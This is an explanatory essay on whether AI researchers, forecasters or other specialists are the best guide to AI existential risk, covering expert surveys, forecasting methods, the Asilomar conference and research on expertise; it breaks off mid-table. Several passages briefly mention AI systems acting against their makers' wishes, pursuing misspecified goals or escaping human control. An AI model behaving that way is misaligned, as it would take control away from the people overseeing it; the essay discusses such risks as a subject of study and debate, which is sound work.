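# Should AI researchers' views be the main evidence about future AI risk?

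## What is being asked, and who might know the answer?

People disagree about how dangerous future artificial intelligence (AI) will be, and no experiment can settle the question in advance. The gravest danger under discussion is existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Few people can check the technical arguments themselves, so many turn first to the researchers who build the technology. Critics reply that knowing how to build a system differs from knowing how it will affect the world, and that futurologists, trained forecasters or specialists in other fields may judge the consequences as well or better.

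### A quarrel over a poll

In September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review against the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had argued that people might be unable to control a machine far cleverer than themselves, with catastrophic results. Etzioni wanted to show that specialists did not share this fear, so he surveyed some of them (AI Impacts, *Etzioni 2016 survey*). In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and significant contributions. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 Fellows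 (41%) who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

Etzioni added the last two figures together. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reported his result that about 92% of the Fellows put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He concluded that few experts saw a threat.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their main objection was that Etzioni had not addressed Bostrom's argument. Bostrom had argued that a machine could do irreversible harm if it pursued badly specified objectives more intelligently than the people who specified them. The argument did not need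 superintelligence to be close, as Bostrom had written in the book, so polling people about dates could not refute it.

Dafoe and Russell also attacked Etzioni's inference. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, but not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had taken the survey himself and answered "more than 25 years", then found that Etzioni's reading put him among the unworried. He and Dafoe wrote that by the same logic, one should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They pointed out that Etzioni could just as well have run the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

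After saying that polls were beside the point, they cited one they considered better. Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. The full results, in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, are weaker evidence than that summary suggests, since only 29 of the hundred replied. On average, those 29 gave a 13% chance to an outcome "on balance bad" and 8% to an existential catastrophe. Bostrom and his co-author, the philosopher Vincent Müller, had put the same question to three other groups. People at two Oxford meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, gave catastrophe a 24% chance, while members of a Greek association of AI researchers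 gave it 6%. The estimate therefore varied fourfold depending on which group was counted as the experts.

The two polls hardly conflict. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. People with that expectation would naturally tick "more than 25 years" for something much smarter. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed and where Dafoe was a research associate, reported that a more detailed comparison by Dafoe and Russell had also found the two sets of results similar. But the two sides used the results differently. Etzioni cited 80 answers about timing to show that the field was calm, while Dafoe and Russell cited 29 answers about harm to show that much of it was not. In a short response, Etzioni apologised for printing an anonymous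 Fellow's comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump. He held to his main point, that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, though the data in this case were opinions.

### Both camps call the same witnesses

Müller and Bostrom cite a survey, reported in 1973 by the AI pioneer Donald Michie, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

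In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers gave a more official verdict. Eric Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, had convened it to consider the field's long-term effects, and AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Etzioni. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the two chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), described the members as "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, or a large-scale loss of control. They wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, but they also suggested outreach to tell outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities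 and very little of the reasoning, so readers in 2009 had to rely mainly on the panel's standing.

About five years later, Bart Selman, the Cornell computer scientist who co-chaired the panel, said in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machines had finally begun to see and hear. He added that the field had not predicted the success of deep learning, the technique responsible, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks before it arrived. This can be read in the researchers' favour, since they responded to evidence when it came. But they had failed to foresee the development that changed their minds, even though it took place in their own speciality, which makes it awkward to rely on their view of the far future.

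By 2015, journalists had been writing that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates might fear AI but that real AI researchers did not, and they tended to quote the same few people, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. The blogger Scott Alexander responded with a list of his own in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). He included only professors with many highly cited papers or respected scientists in industry, and only those with several strong statements on record about a near-term singularity (roughly, an intelligence explosion and its aftermath) or extreme risk. The list included Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, David McAllester, who had sat on the 2009 panel, and, from an earlier generation, Alan Turing. The criteria also admitted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines to succeed humanity and welcomed it,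 so the list shows that eminent researchers took superintelligence seriously, not that they all feared it.

Alexander doubted that the field had split into two camps. He thought sceptics and believers both wanted a few good people to start working on the problem, without panic or bans. LeCun, the most vocal sceptic, had said that even a very unlikely and distant risk deserved precautionary thought. Alexander thought the real disagreement was about when to start preparing.

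These appeals to experts keep recurring. After hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023, the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, presented it as the experts' common assessment, though *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts that AI experts were deeply divided. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development. That September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of those companies, with a post accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post drew more than 110 million views, and readers were startled to learn that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher.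 Within days, Zeteo published *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a list of nine alarmed experts. A team at University College London has also taken Etzioni's side. It surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and presented the results in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with the answer "Our survey suggests not". In November 2026, however, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported another survey in which over half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

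### Who might know

A forecast of catastrophe depends on the answers to several questions. Will anyone build a sufficiently capable system, and when? Will it act against its makers' wishes, or will somebody use it to do harm? Will the safeguards hold? How will companies, armies and governments behave in the meantime? Etzioni asked his Fellows only about the first. No single occupation covers them all, so it helps to know what each group of supposed experts works on.

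AI researchers publish research on AI or build AI systems. They design and train models, run experiments and try to explain the results, usually within one branch of AI, such as computer vision. Those who work for the companies that build the leading models are developers, and they can see systems before outsiders do.

AI safety researchers work on preventing harm from AI. They test models for dangerous skills or deceptive behaviour, study how models work internally and devise ways of supervising them. Many also build AI systems, so safety researchers and AI developers overlap. Paul Christiano wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later helped to found Anthropic. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. The computer scientist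 Roman Yampolskiy still thinks the distinction between the two groups is decisive. He argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that most AI researchers are the "wrong experts" on danger, just as someone who knows everything about cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. The point is fair, but Yampolskiy works on AI safety, so he is arguing for the authority of his own profession.

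Futurologists, or futurists, study or write about the long-term future across many fields. They extrapolate trends, compare past technologies and construct scenarios. The futurist the 2009 panel had in mind was Ray Kurzweil, who is widely known for predicting the singularity. Bostrom, who has written about many kinds of catastrophe, fits better in this group than among the AI researchers.

Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. They look up how often similar events have happened, read about the question, estimate a probability and revise it as news arrives. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, but its use has changed. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent work on AI forecasting applies it to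 the pooled predictions of several professional forecasters, which is a higher standard than a single superforecaster's predictions.

Other specialists study the things AI would affect. Economists estimate how quickly firms adopt a technology and how adoption affects wages and growth. Security analysts study how attackers choose their methods and how states respond to threats. In forecasting studies, a "domain expert" is any participant whom the organisers chose for knowledge of the subject rather than for a forecasting record, so the term can mean an AI researcher in one study and an economist in another. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, puts questions each month to a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, as its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains.

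### Scoring a forecast

To compare such people, we need forecasts that can prove more or less accurate. A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event defined clearly enough that everyone can later agree whether it happened. Etzioni's Fellows ticked a box instead of giving probabilities, so nobody knows how sure they were.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of a hundred events, about twenty of them occur. Calibration alone is of limited use. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

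The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared difference between each stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all *N* questions:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to each of three events, and two of them happen. The squared errors are 0.01 for each event that happened and 0.81 for the one that didn't, for an average of about 0.28. Saying 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25, even though the 90% forecasts leaned the right way on two of the three events.

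Most good forecasts start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Election forecasters have many earlier elections to use, but it is hard to decide which past events are the same kind as an AI catastrophe. No new technology has wiped out humanity, which suggests a very low probability. But no earlier technology was meant to out-think its makers, and if one had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to record it. Yampolskiy reprints an argument from a list of remarks by AI researchers that Russell thought they would regret: machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. A base rate of zero is a reason to start with a low estimate, but it cannot show that the true probability is zero.

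Forecasts of extinction are also hard to score. If extinction happens, nobody is left to score them. If it does not, a forecaster who said 1% takes a penalty of 0.0001 and one who said 10% takes 0.01. That gap is smaller than the gap between saying 60% and saying 58% about an ordinary event that then occurs, yet the two forecasters might want very different laws. Forecasts of the milestones on the way are not much easier to score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the methods in use, counts the experts' lack of a track record on AGI itself as the most important weakness of expert surveys, since it makes their calibration hard to check. Nobody else has such a record either. Anyone comparing the groups therefore has to use results from questions that did resolve, and then judge how far the skill carries over.

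### Some evidence, the best evidence, or the last word

"AI researchers are worried" and "AI researchers are not worried" can each support claims of quite different strength, and people slide between them.

The mildest claim is that researchers' views are some evidence. An opinion is evidence if people are more likely to hold it when it is true. Suppose researchers would warn of high risk with probability 0.6 if the risk is high and 0.3 if it is low. Their warning then doubles the odds that the risk is high, and someone who began at 10% should move to about 18%. If researchers would be equally likely to warn in both cases, out of temperament or self-interest, the warning should not change anyone's estimate. In the comments under his list, Alexander complained about critics who dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because the two objections together rule out "ever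 trusting anyone". Both objections could be true, as a commenter replied, but bias and ignorance usually weaken testimony without making it worthless, and only a strange sort of bias would make someone's daily contact with these systems wholly uninformative.

The claim that AI researchers are the best single source is stronger. It compares them with other groups, so facts about AI researchers alone cannot establish it. They might be well informed and still forecast less accurately than superforecasters. Or they might forecast AI capabilities better than anyone else but predict society's response less well than economists and security analysts. Calling researchers' views the "main evidence" usually means that their estimates should carry the most weight when these groups disagree.

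The strongest claim is that AI researchers' opinion settles the matter, so everyone else should defer to them. Deferring means adopting someone's judgement because of who they are, not because you have checked their reasons. Etzioni invited deference with an article subtitle about asking "the people who should really know". In the best parts of their reply, Dafoe and Russell rejected it and sent readers back to the argument. The philosopher David Thorstad does the same from the sceptical side. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* opens with the 2009 panel, but his case rests on diminishing returns to research and doesn't depend on the panel. Etzioni later moved in this direction too. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum summary, lists warning signs he proposed, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, that people could watch for without taking anyone's word.

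Yampolskiy rejects deference to majorities outright. If every mathematician believed that 2 + 2 = 5, he writes, it would still be wrong. That is true, but someone who could not add would be reasonable to believe the mathematicians, and Yampolskiy himself appeals elsewhere in the same paper to open letters signed by thousands of leading practitioners. Deference to mathematicians is reasonable because they have proofs and check one another's. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk and is worried by it, concedes that the arguments about superintelligence have nothing comparable behind them yet. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) calls them speculative in the way that Svante Arrhenius's estimate of global warming was in 1896, about eighty years before climate scientists reached a consensus. Arrhenius was right, but a layman who polled his colleagues in the meantime would not have found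 that out. Cotra thinks AI researchers could still build a consensus solid enough to support technical standards, through experiments, argument and keeping track of whose predictions come true, but she does not think they have one now.

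## Does building AI make someone an expert on its future?

If AI researchers have no settled science of AI risk to report, the case for listening to them first rests on what they learn by building the systems. Critics think that building teaches them little about the long run. Set out in steps, the criticism goes:

1. Building a technology is one skill, and predicting what it will do to the world over decades is another.
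2. People can have the first skill without the second.
3. AI researchers earned their standing by showing the first.
4. Nobody has special authority on a question without having shown the skill it calls for.
5. So AI researchers have no special authority on the long-term future of AI.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. Nobody would have expected the designers of early car engines to foresee the suburbs. The fourth step goes too far, because people can deserve a hearing for what they know, even without a proven skill at prediction. A ship's engineer may be unable to navigate, but the captain should still ask the engineer whether the engine will last the voyage. Applied strictly, the fourth step would also exclude futurists and superforecasters, who also lack the record it requires. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that building AI does not make someone an authority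 on all its consequences. AI builders have more authority the more the future depends on what they know.

### Farmers, futurists or the livestock?

Farming is a more familiar case. If a government wants to know what agriculture will look like in thirty years, should it ask farmers or futurists?

A comparison with farming can support relying on AI researchers. Farmers know what a cow costs to keep, which machines break down in mud and why last decade's promising crop never caught on. A futurist who has never run a farm may predict things that no farmer would buy. On this reading, the government should obviously ask farmers about the future of farming, and anyone wondering about the future of AI should ask the people who build it.

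Comparing AI researchers to farmers can also give a reason to doubt that building AI makes someone an expert on its future. Farmers know how to raise cattle this year, but that is little help in predicting whether people will still eat beef in thirty years, what trade treaties will allow, or whether factories will grow the meat instead. Farmers may even be slow to see that last possibility because they have put their savings into land and animals.

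The livestock in this analogy represent people who are affected by a technology but have no technical knowledge of it. For AI, that means nearly everyone. Asking them what will happen seems absurd, but asking them whether the result will be good seems less so. A farmer who predicts that the beef industry will prosper may be right, but that future would still be bad for the cattle. Unlike cattle, people can also say what they fear and vote accordingly, which changes what happens.

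The history of farming doesn't clearly show whether the people who work in a field are experts on its future. The philosopher Magnus Vinding notes in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* that virtually everyone farmed a couple of centuries ago, while only a couple of percent of people in developed countries do so now. The tractors, chemical fertilisers and factory wages that caused this shift came largely from outside farming, so knowing how to farm was poor preparation for foreseeing them. But it isn't obvious who would have done better. And because nearly everyone farmed, asking farmers would have been almost the same as asking the people affected.

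Farmers today also disagree with one another. The National Farmers' Union in Britain argues that new machines could draw younger, more skilled technical workers into an ageing workforce, according to *The fourth agricultural revolution is coming but who will really benefit*. Workers whom the machines might replace are less keen. Some farmers in the article's research were optimistic about a high-tech future, while others worried about farms with little capital or poor broadband. These answers mix forecasts with reports of who stands to lose. They are still useful, because a farmer with poor broadband knows something about how fast the machines will spread that their designers may have missed.

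*Artificial intelligence and animal farming* (2026) presents a scenario of how AI might change livestock farming by 2032, based on several rounds of consultation with stakeholders from more than one group. The animals' interests were represented only through people's concern for them, such as the worry that AI will help a harmful industry continue. Consulting this widely can catch things that one profession would overlook. But a scenario is one possible course of events with no probability attached, so even in 2032 it will be hard to tell how well the stakeholders judged.

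### The cake-bakers and the biologists

In a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one member doubted that AI researchers were the best people to predict when human-level AI would arrive or what would follow. The member suggested that excellent bakers are not especially good at predicting the future of the cake industry or how cake affects people's health. Baking experience surely helps a little, the member thought, but someone with a background in forecasting would probably do better.

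One reply to the comparison between AI researchers and bakers was that AI researchers have important information that other people lack. Another was that there may be no good general predictors of such things, and that if there were, their ignorance of AI would make their forecasts worthless. Forecasting records can test that strong claim. The same critic also noted that machines now make much of the world's cake, so the engineers who design production lines are shaping the industry's future. They are builders too, but a survey of bakers would miss them. A poll of AI researchers shortly before deep learning succeeded would have had a similar problem.

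The group also discussed the February 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where the AAAI's panel on AI would meet in 2009. About 150 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met there to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. According to *New report* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, people cite the conference as a case of scientists who spotted a danger early and acted. Critics complain that the organisers gathered experts on splicing DNA to settle questions about disease, and left out the epidemiologists who could have said how an escaped microbe might spread.

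The complaint is largely fair. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Donald Fredrickson (1991) recounts that Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who chaired the Asilomar conference, chose the final guests himself from the elite of molecular biology. The printed list of participants includes nobody from a department of epidemiology. On the second day, one working group proposed elaborate restrictions on experiments with altered bacteria. Ephraim Anderson, a British scientist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked which of the group's members had experience handling organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they probably all had too little.

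But Anderson, who knew about epidemics, thought the danger was smaller than many geneticists did. He and a colleague from a poultry research station presented experiments suggesting that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* was unlikely to pass genes to other gut bacteria. The working group's report included similar calculations, but the debate moved too fast for people to take them in. Two years later a conference at Falmouth dismissed the fear that this strain might become a dangerous germ, so Anderson seems to have been right. Consulting a wider range of experts about AI could likewise lower the estimate of risk as well as raise it.

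Fredrickson objects to judging the conference by what happened afterwards, since the participants could not have known it. That is fair to the participants, but the outcome is still the best evidence of whose advice was worth having.

The few outsiders who did attend included four lawyers, who told the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would insist on a say, and that government would end up making the rules. This alarmed the scientists, who resolved to unite and finish the rules themselves. The lawyers' prediction held up well. Towns, states and Congress drafted bills to govern laboratory research, and the dispute lasted about five years.

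Still, it was biologists who had noticed the danger. In 1971 Berg was planning to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*. His student Janet Mertz mentioned the plan at a workshop, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. An epidemiologist would have been unlikely to object, because few people outside a handful of laboratories knew the experiment was possible.

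Nobody at the Asilomar conference spoke for the people the research might harm. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter that asked for public participation and doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own. The conference did not formally discuss it. At a scientific meeting fifty years later, Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy, argued that Asilomar had taught people to put technical experts, rather than the public, at the centre of such disputes. Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy* adds that only scientists attended. Lawyers and 16 journalists were there too, but the article is right that the agenda was narrow. The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar tried to do better by inviting social scientists, policymakers and people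 from the Global South and China, as Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* describes.

Some of the laboratories' neighbours got a say soon after the Asilomar conference. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), which reports on a workshop about microbes made of mirror-image molecules, describes how residents' fears about gene splicing led Cambridge, Massachusetts, to pass strict rules for university laboratories. The biotech industry challenged the rules in court and lost. Biogen then chose Cambridge for its pilot plant because the rules were clear and consistent, and the city became the world's leading centre for biotechnology. Harvard and MIT presumably contributed a good deal to that. The residents were not good forecasters of accidents, since none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared by the time Fredrickson wrote, but their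 rules seem to have suited the industry better than it expected.

### Which expert for which question

At Asilomar, different people were right about different parts of the problem. The same may be true of AI risk, which depends on what systems will be able to do and when, how they will behave, how people will deploy them, and how institutions will respond.

AI researchers, especially developers, have the best claim to expertise on the first part. The essayist Brian Tomasik argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that developers, at least, would notice a system's progress because they "live and breathe performance numbers". He was replying to Bostrom's suggestion that progress might escape notice until the system crossed some threshold. Outsiders can badly misjudge what computers can do. Vinding, for example, cited meaningful conversation with people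 as something computers could not do, and chatbots have since made the example obsolete. But developers also sometimes need help to recognise what they have built. A programmer may need a virologist to tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

AI builders have a weaker claim to expertise on timing. Tomasik, who has a background in programming, reports that his time estimates for coding tasks are often wrong by a factor of 2, and sometimes by 4 or even 10, even when he has done many similar tasks. He argues that someone whose median estimate for AGI is 100 years could likewise easily be wrong by a factor of 2, and should not be surprised by anything between 25 and 400 years. Timing also depends on things that programmers don't control. Members of the reading group pointed out that spending on AI research would follow sales, government investment and regulation. Vinding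 argues that even the best programmers know only a tiny part of how to make better machines, because other people have to mine, refine and transport the materials, build the hardware and supply the power. He concludes that progress will stay gradual. Even readers who doubt that conclusion can agree that economists and specialists in chips or energy have something to add.

AI safety researchers specialise in how advanced systems will behave, and in particular whether they will act against their makers' wishes. Other AI researchers may know little about this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them, in which case the pattern would be weak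 evidence about whether the worry is justified. Either way, a researcher's lack of concern is weak evidence against the arguments if the researcher has never looked into them. Practical experience is also relevant, and it can be a reason for less concern. Vinding complains that people who worry about AI safety underestimate how hard ordinary programmers already work to make software do what they intend.

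Questions about deployment usually need both AI researchers and experts in the field the AI could affect. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* examines whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, might help someone cause an epidemic. The researchers asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that risk would change if LLMs reached certain capabilities or if various safeguards were in place. The experts thought the risk would rise substantially if LLMs passed certain performance tests. It makes sense for AI researchers to find out whether a model passes the tests, and for biologists to judge what an attacker could do with one that does.

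AI researchers have no obvious advantage in predicting how institutions will respond over the lawyers, political scientists and historians who study institutions. People disagree about how much this matters. Tomasik observes that if a few developers are going to determine the outcome, anyone who wants to influence it should concentrate on them and their military or corporate leaders. If AI changes society more slowly, which he thought more likely, governments and non-technical thinkers will shape the outcome too. So people need a forecast of how AI will develop before they can decide whose forecasts to seek, and those who expect a sudden leap will give more weight to the people building AI.

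Some organisers of expert studies already define expertise broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. Its 272 participants qualified by working on AI risk for at least two years or producing at least three substantial works on it, and they did not need to have built AI systems. About 57% had expertise in failures of governance, and 46% in AI that pursues its own goals against human ones. Of the 227 whose employers appear in the breakdown, 102 worked at universities and only nine at companies building the leading models. A panel like this covers more of the problem than Etzioni's Fellows did, but it includes few of the people who see new systems first.

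Politicians tend to distinguish less between kinds of expertise. They have often deferred to an "AI expert community" that *Making AI Inevitable* describes as an overlapping set of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers. A minister who takes advice from one of these people may not know which part of the problem that adviser understands.

### Security officials and students of the long run

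In Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?*, the economist Tyler Cowen looks to national security specialists rather than AI researchers. He points out that they confront dangerous risks all the time, have to form an overall judgement about how to respond, and have studied how destructive acts spread through a society and its economy. Yet he has not seen large numbers of them resign to warn the world about AI. He suggests they may be used to living with serious risks.

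Cowen is right that these people know things about misuse and conflict that few AI researchers know, but his inference from their silence is much weaker. An official who feared AI might stay in the job to do something about it, and one who had never examined the technology would have no reason to resign. Applying the same test to AI researchers also gives an awkward result, since it would suggest that some of the people closest to the technology are alarmed. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most influential AI researchers, left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026 caused a sensation.

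Cowen also thinks that people's views on AI mostly follow from their priors, the general beliefs they held beforehand, because they have little else to go on. His own priors are that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that the world has survived great technological upheavals before, that nations will always be rivals, and that intellectuals too easily talk themselves into expecting doom. He describes the critics of AI as thinking the world is more fragile and expecting AIs to coordinate easily with one another. He then asks who is an expert on which priors are more realistic, and leaves the question open. That question weakens his own appeal to security specialists, because their calm may come from their priors too.

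A contributor to an online forum suggested asking experts on humanity's long-term future. This person argued that the belief that AI threatens humanity is partly about AI and partly about where history is going, and that it contradicts many other things intelligent people believe about the future. On this view, asking only AI experts is like asking only Bible scholars whether the Bible describes God correctly. Someone who wants to know which religion is true should ask people who have studied religions in general.

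The analogy illustrates a real bias. People who spend years on one account of the future are likely to have found it interesting or plausible to begin with. But the contributor admitted that experts on the long-term future are hard to identify. Politicians, historians, economists and philosophers were all candidates, and superforecasters were perhaps the best. A historian may expect the next century to resemble the last simply because they have never thought about AI. Another participant in the discussion noted that religious beliefs vary by region, and that schools of thought in philosophy and economics also cluster by place. If training shapes opinion that strongly, the views of a panel of generalists may mainly reflect where its members studied.

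### Forecasters who can change the outcome

The comparison with farming fails because AI researchers may have more power over their field's future than farmers do. An ordinary farmer can do little about what agriculture becomes, since millions of other people shape the market. But a few AI companies decide which of the leading systems exist, so a researcher who predicts that somebody will build a dangerous system may be the person who builds it or refuses to.

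Berg was in that position. After Pollack's call he consulted other colleagues, then postponed moving the viral genes into *E. coli*. In 1971, the best way for an outsider to estimate the chance of an accident with that experiment was to ask Berg whether he meant to go ahead. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment, and they did so until the Asilomar conference. The day after it ended, a US government committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the meeting's legacy more in scientists regulating themselves than in any particular rule.

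AI researchers know their own plans, which is a reason to listen to them even if they are not skilled forecasters. They would also die with everyone else if AI caused human extinction, so they have a motive to think carefully about the worst case. That motive is weaker for smaller harms, such as lost jobs, because the builders may profit while other people bear the losses.

Knowing someone's plans is most useful when that person is free to carry them out and will not change their mind. AI developers compete with one another, and the employees who turned to the US government in July 2026 seem to have doubted that their companies would slow down alone. People also change their minds. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, sat on the committee that called for the pause in July 1974. Seven months later, at Asilomar, he demanded an end to it and was one of the four or five people who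 voted against the agreement that replaced it.

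## When does expertise produce reliable forecasts?

Watson and Berg were both experts, so an outsider choosing between their advice in 1975 could not have used expertise to decide. It would have helped more to know whether their kind of experience makes people's predictions accurate. Psychologists have studied this question in dozens of professions and found that the answer varies widely among them.

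### Nurses and stock traders

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain the variation in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The two psychologists had seen opposite results from expert judgment. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one plan at a fire and found that one was enough. Kahneman had begun his career assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He was sure he could tell who would do well, but the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

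Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but they settled on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what is coming, and the expert needs long practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and worked out a list of signs, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. A stock trader gets plenty of practice and very fast feedback but has no reliable signs to learn, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price.

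Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. His confidence must have grown with every case. Kahneman and Klein found that people's confidence is generally a poor guide to whether their intuitions are right.

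Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers disagreed about how competent experts are because they had studied different professions. Those who studied physicists had a higher opinion of experts than those who studied clinical psychologists. His review found skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Experts tended to do well when outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and the thing they were judging didn't change as they judged it. People, markets and foreign governments do change, and they may react to the forecast.

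Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, one of professions where experts perform well and one of professions where they perform poorly. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a firm and much worse at noticing fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is the normal case. Financial analysts, for example, may judge well whether a company will succeed but badly whether its shares are cheap. Neither the analysts nor their clients can easily see where the skill stops. Good feedback on short-term tasks makes professionals confident, and they become confident about long-term tasks too, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

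### Tetlock's experts

Political forecasting was Kahneman and Klein's main example of a task at which experience doesn't help. Their evidence came from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by Tetlock, who spent almost twenty years collecting predictions from 284 political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* explains that each question had three possible answers, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. For example, the economy might grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. Dan Gardner and Tetlock count some 28,000 predictions in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives a figure of more than 82,000, probably because it counts each of the three ratings separately.

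Tetlock also asked the experts about subjects outside their own fields, so he could compare specialists with well-informed outsiders. The specialists had little advantage. The economist John Kay describes the outsiders as knowing what anyone could learn from reading a serious newspaper carefully. Both groups did much better than undergraduates who had only a one-page summary. Knowledge therefore helped a good deal up to a point, but almost not at all beyond it. Gardner and Tetlock put that point at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*, and think that doctorates and Nobel prizes add very little after that.

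Tetlock also compared the experts with random guessing and with mechanical rules. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives the results from the book on a technical accuracy score, where higher is better and the average expert came out at zero:

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted to past data | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.035 |
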